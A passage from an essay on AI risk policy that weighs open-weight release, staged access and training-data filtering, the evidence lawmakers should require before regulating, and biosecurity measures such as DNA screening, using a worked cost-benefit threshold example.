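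The benefits of releasing a model's weights might well exceed the value of keeping the option to withhold them. Open-weight models let researchers with little money study and adapt advanced systems, and let hospitals keep patients' data on their own computers. If similar models can already be downloaded, withholding one may prevent very little harm. A developer can keep some of the option to withhold by giving the model first to auditors and then to gradually larger groups. It can also remove hazardous material from the training data before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added later, but they warn that it may weaken useful abilities.

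Legislatures can reverse a law, but they are slow, and a law binds every developer, including those whose models pose little risk. A law that requires the wrong safeguard therefore burdens all of them, which justifies asking for more evidence than a single company needs for a temporary filter. However, companies that don't bear the full harm will require too much evidence before they act, and a law may be the only way to correct this. Lawmakers can limit the damage from a mistaken law by setting an expiry date, or by stating in advance which test results would lead them to tighten or relax the rule.

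Laws that make companies produce good evidence need much less support. In the example, requiring the trial with 90% power would be worth up to $19 million a year for each such model if companies acted on the results. By comparison, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

Like DNA screening, some other measures would help whether or not AI adds to the danger. Bengio and colleagues also mention monitoring for new diseases and reducing the spread of infections indoors, both of which could limit accidents or natural outbreaks. Suppose one of these costs $50 million a year, saves $40 million regardless of AI, and prevents a further $1 billion in losses if AI is dangerous. The disputed risk then has to justify only $10 million of the cost, so the threshold falls from 5% to 1%, and even the sceptic who starts at 2% should support the measure.
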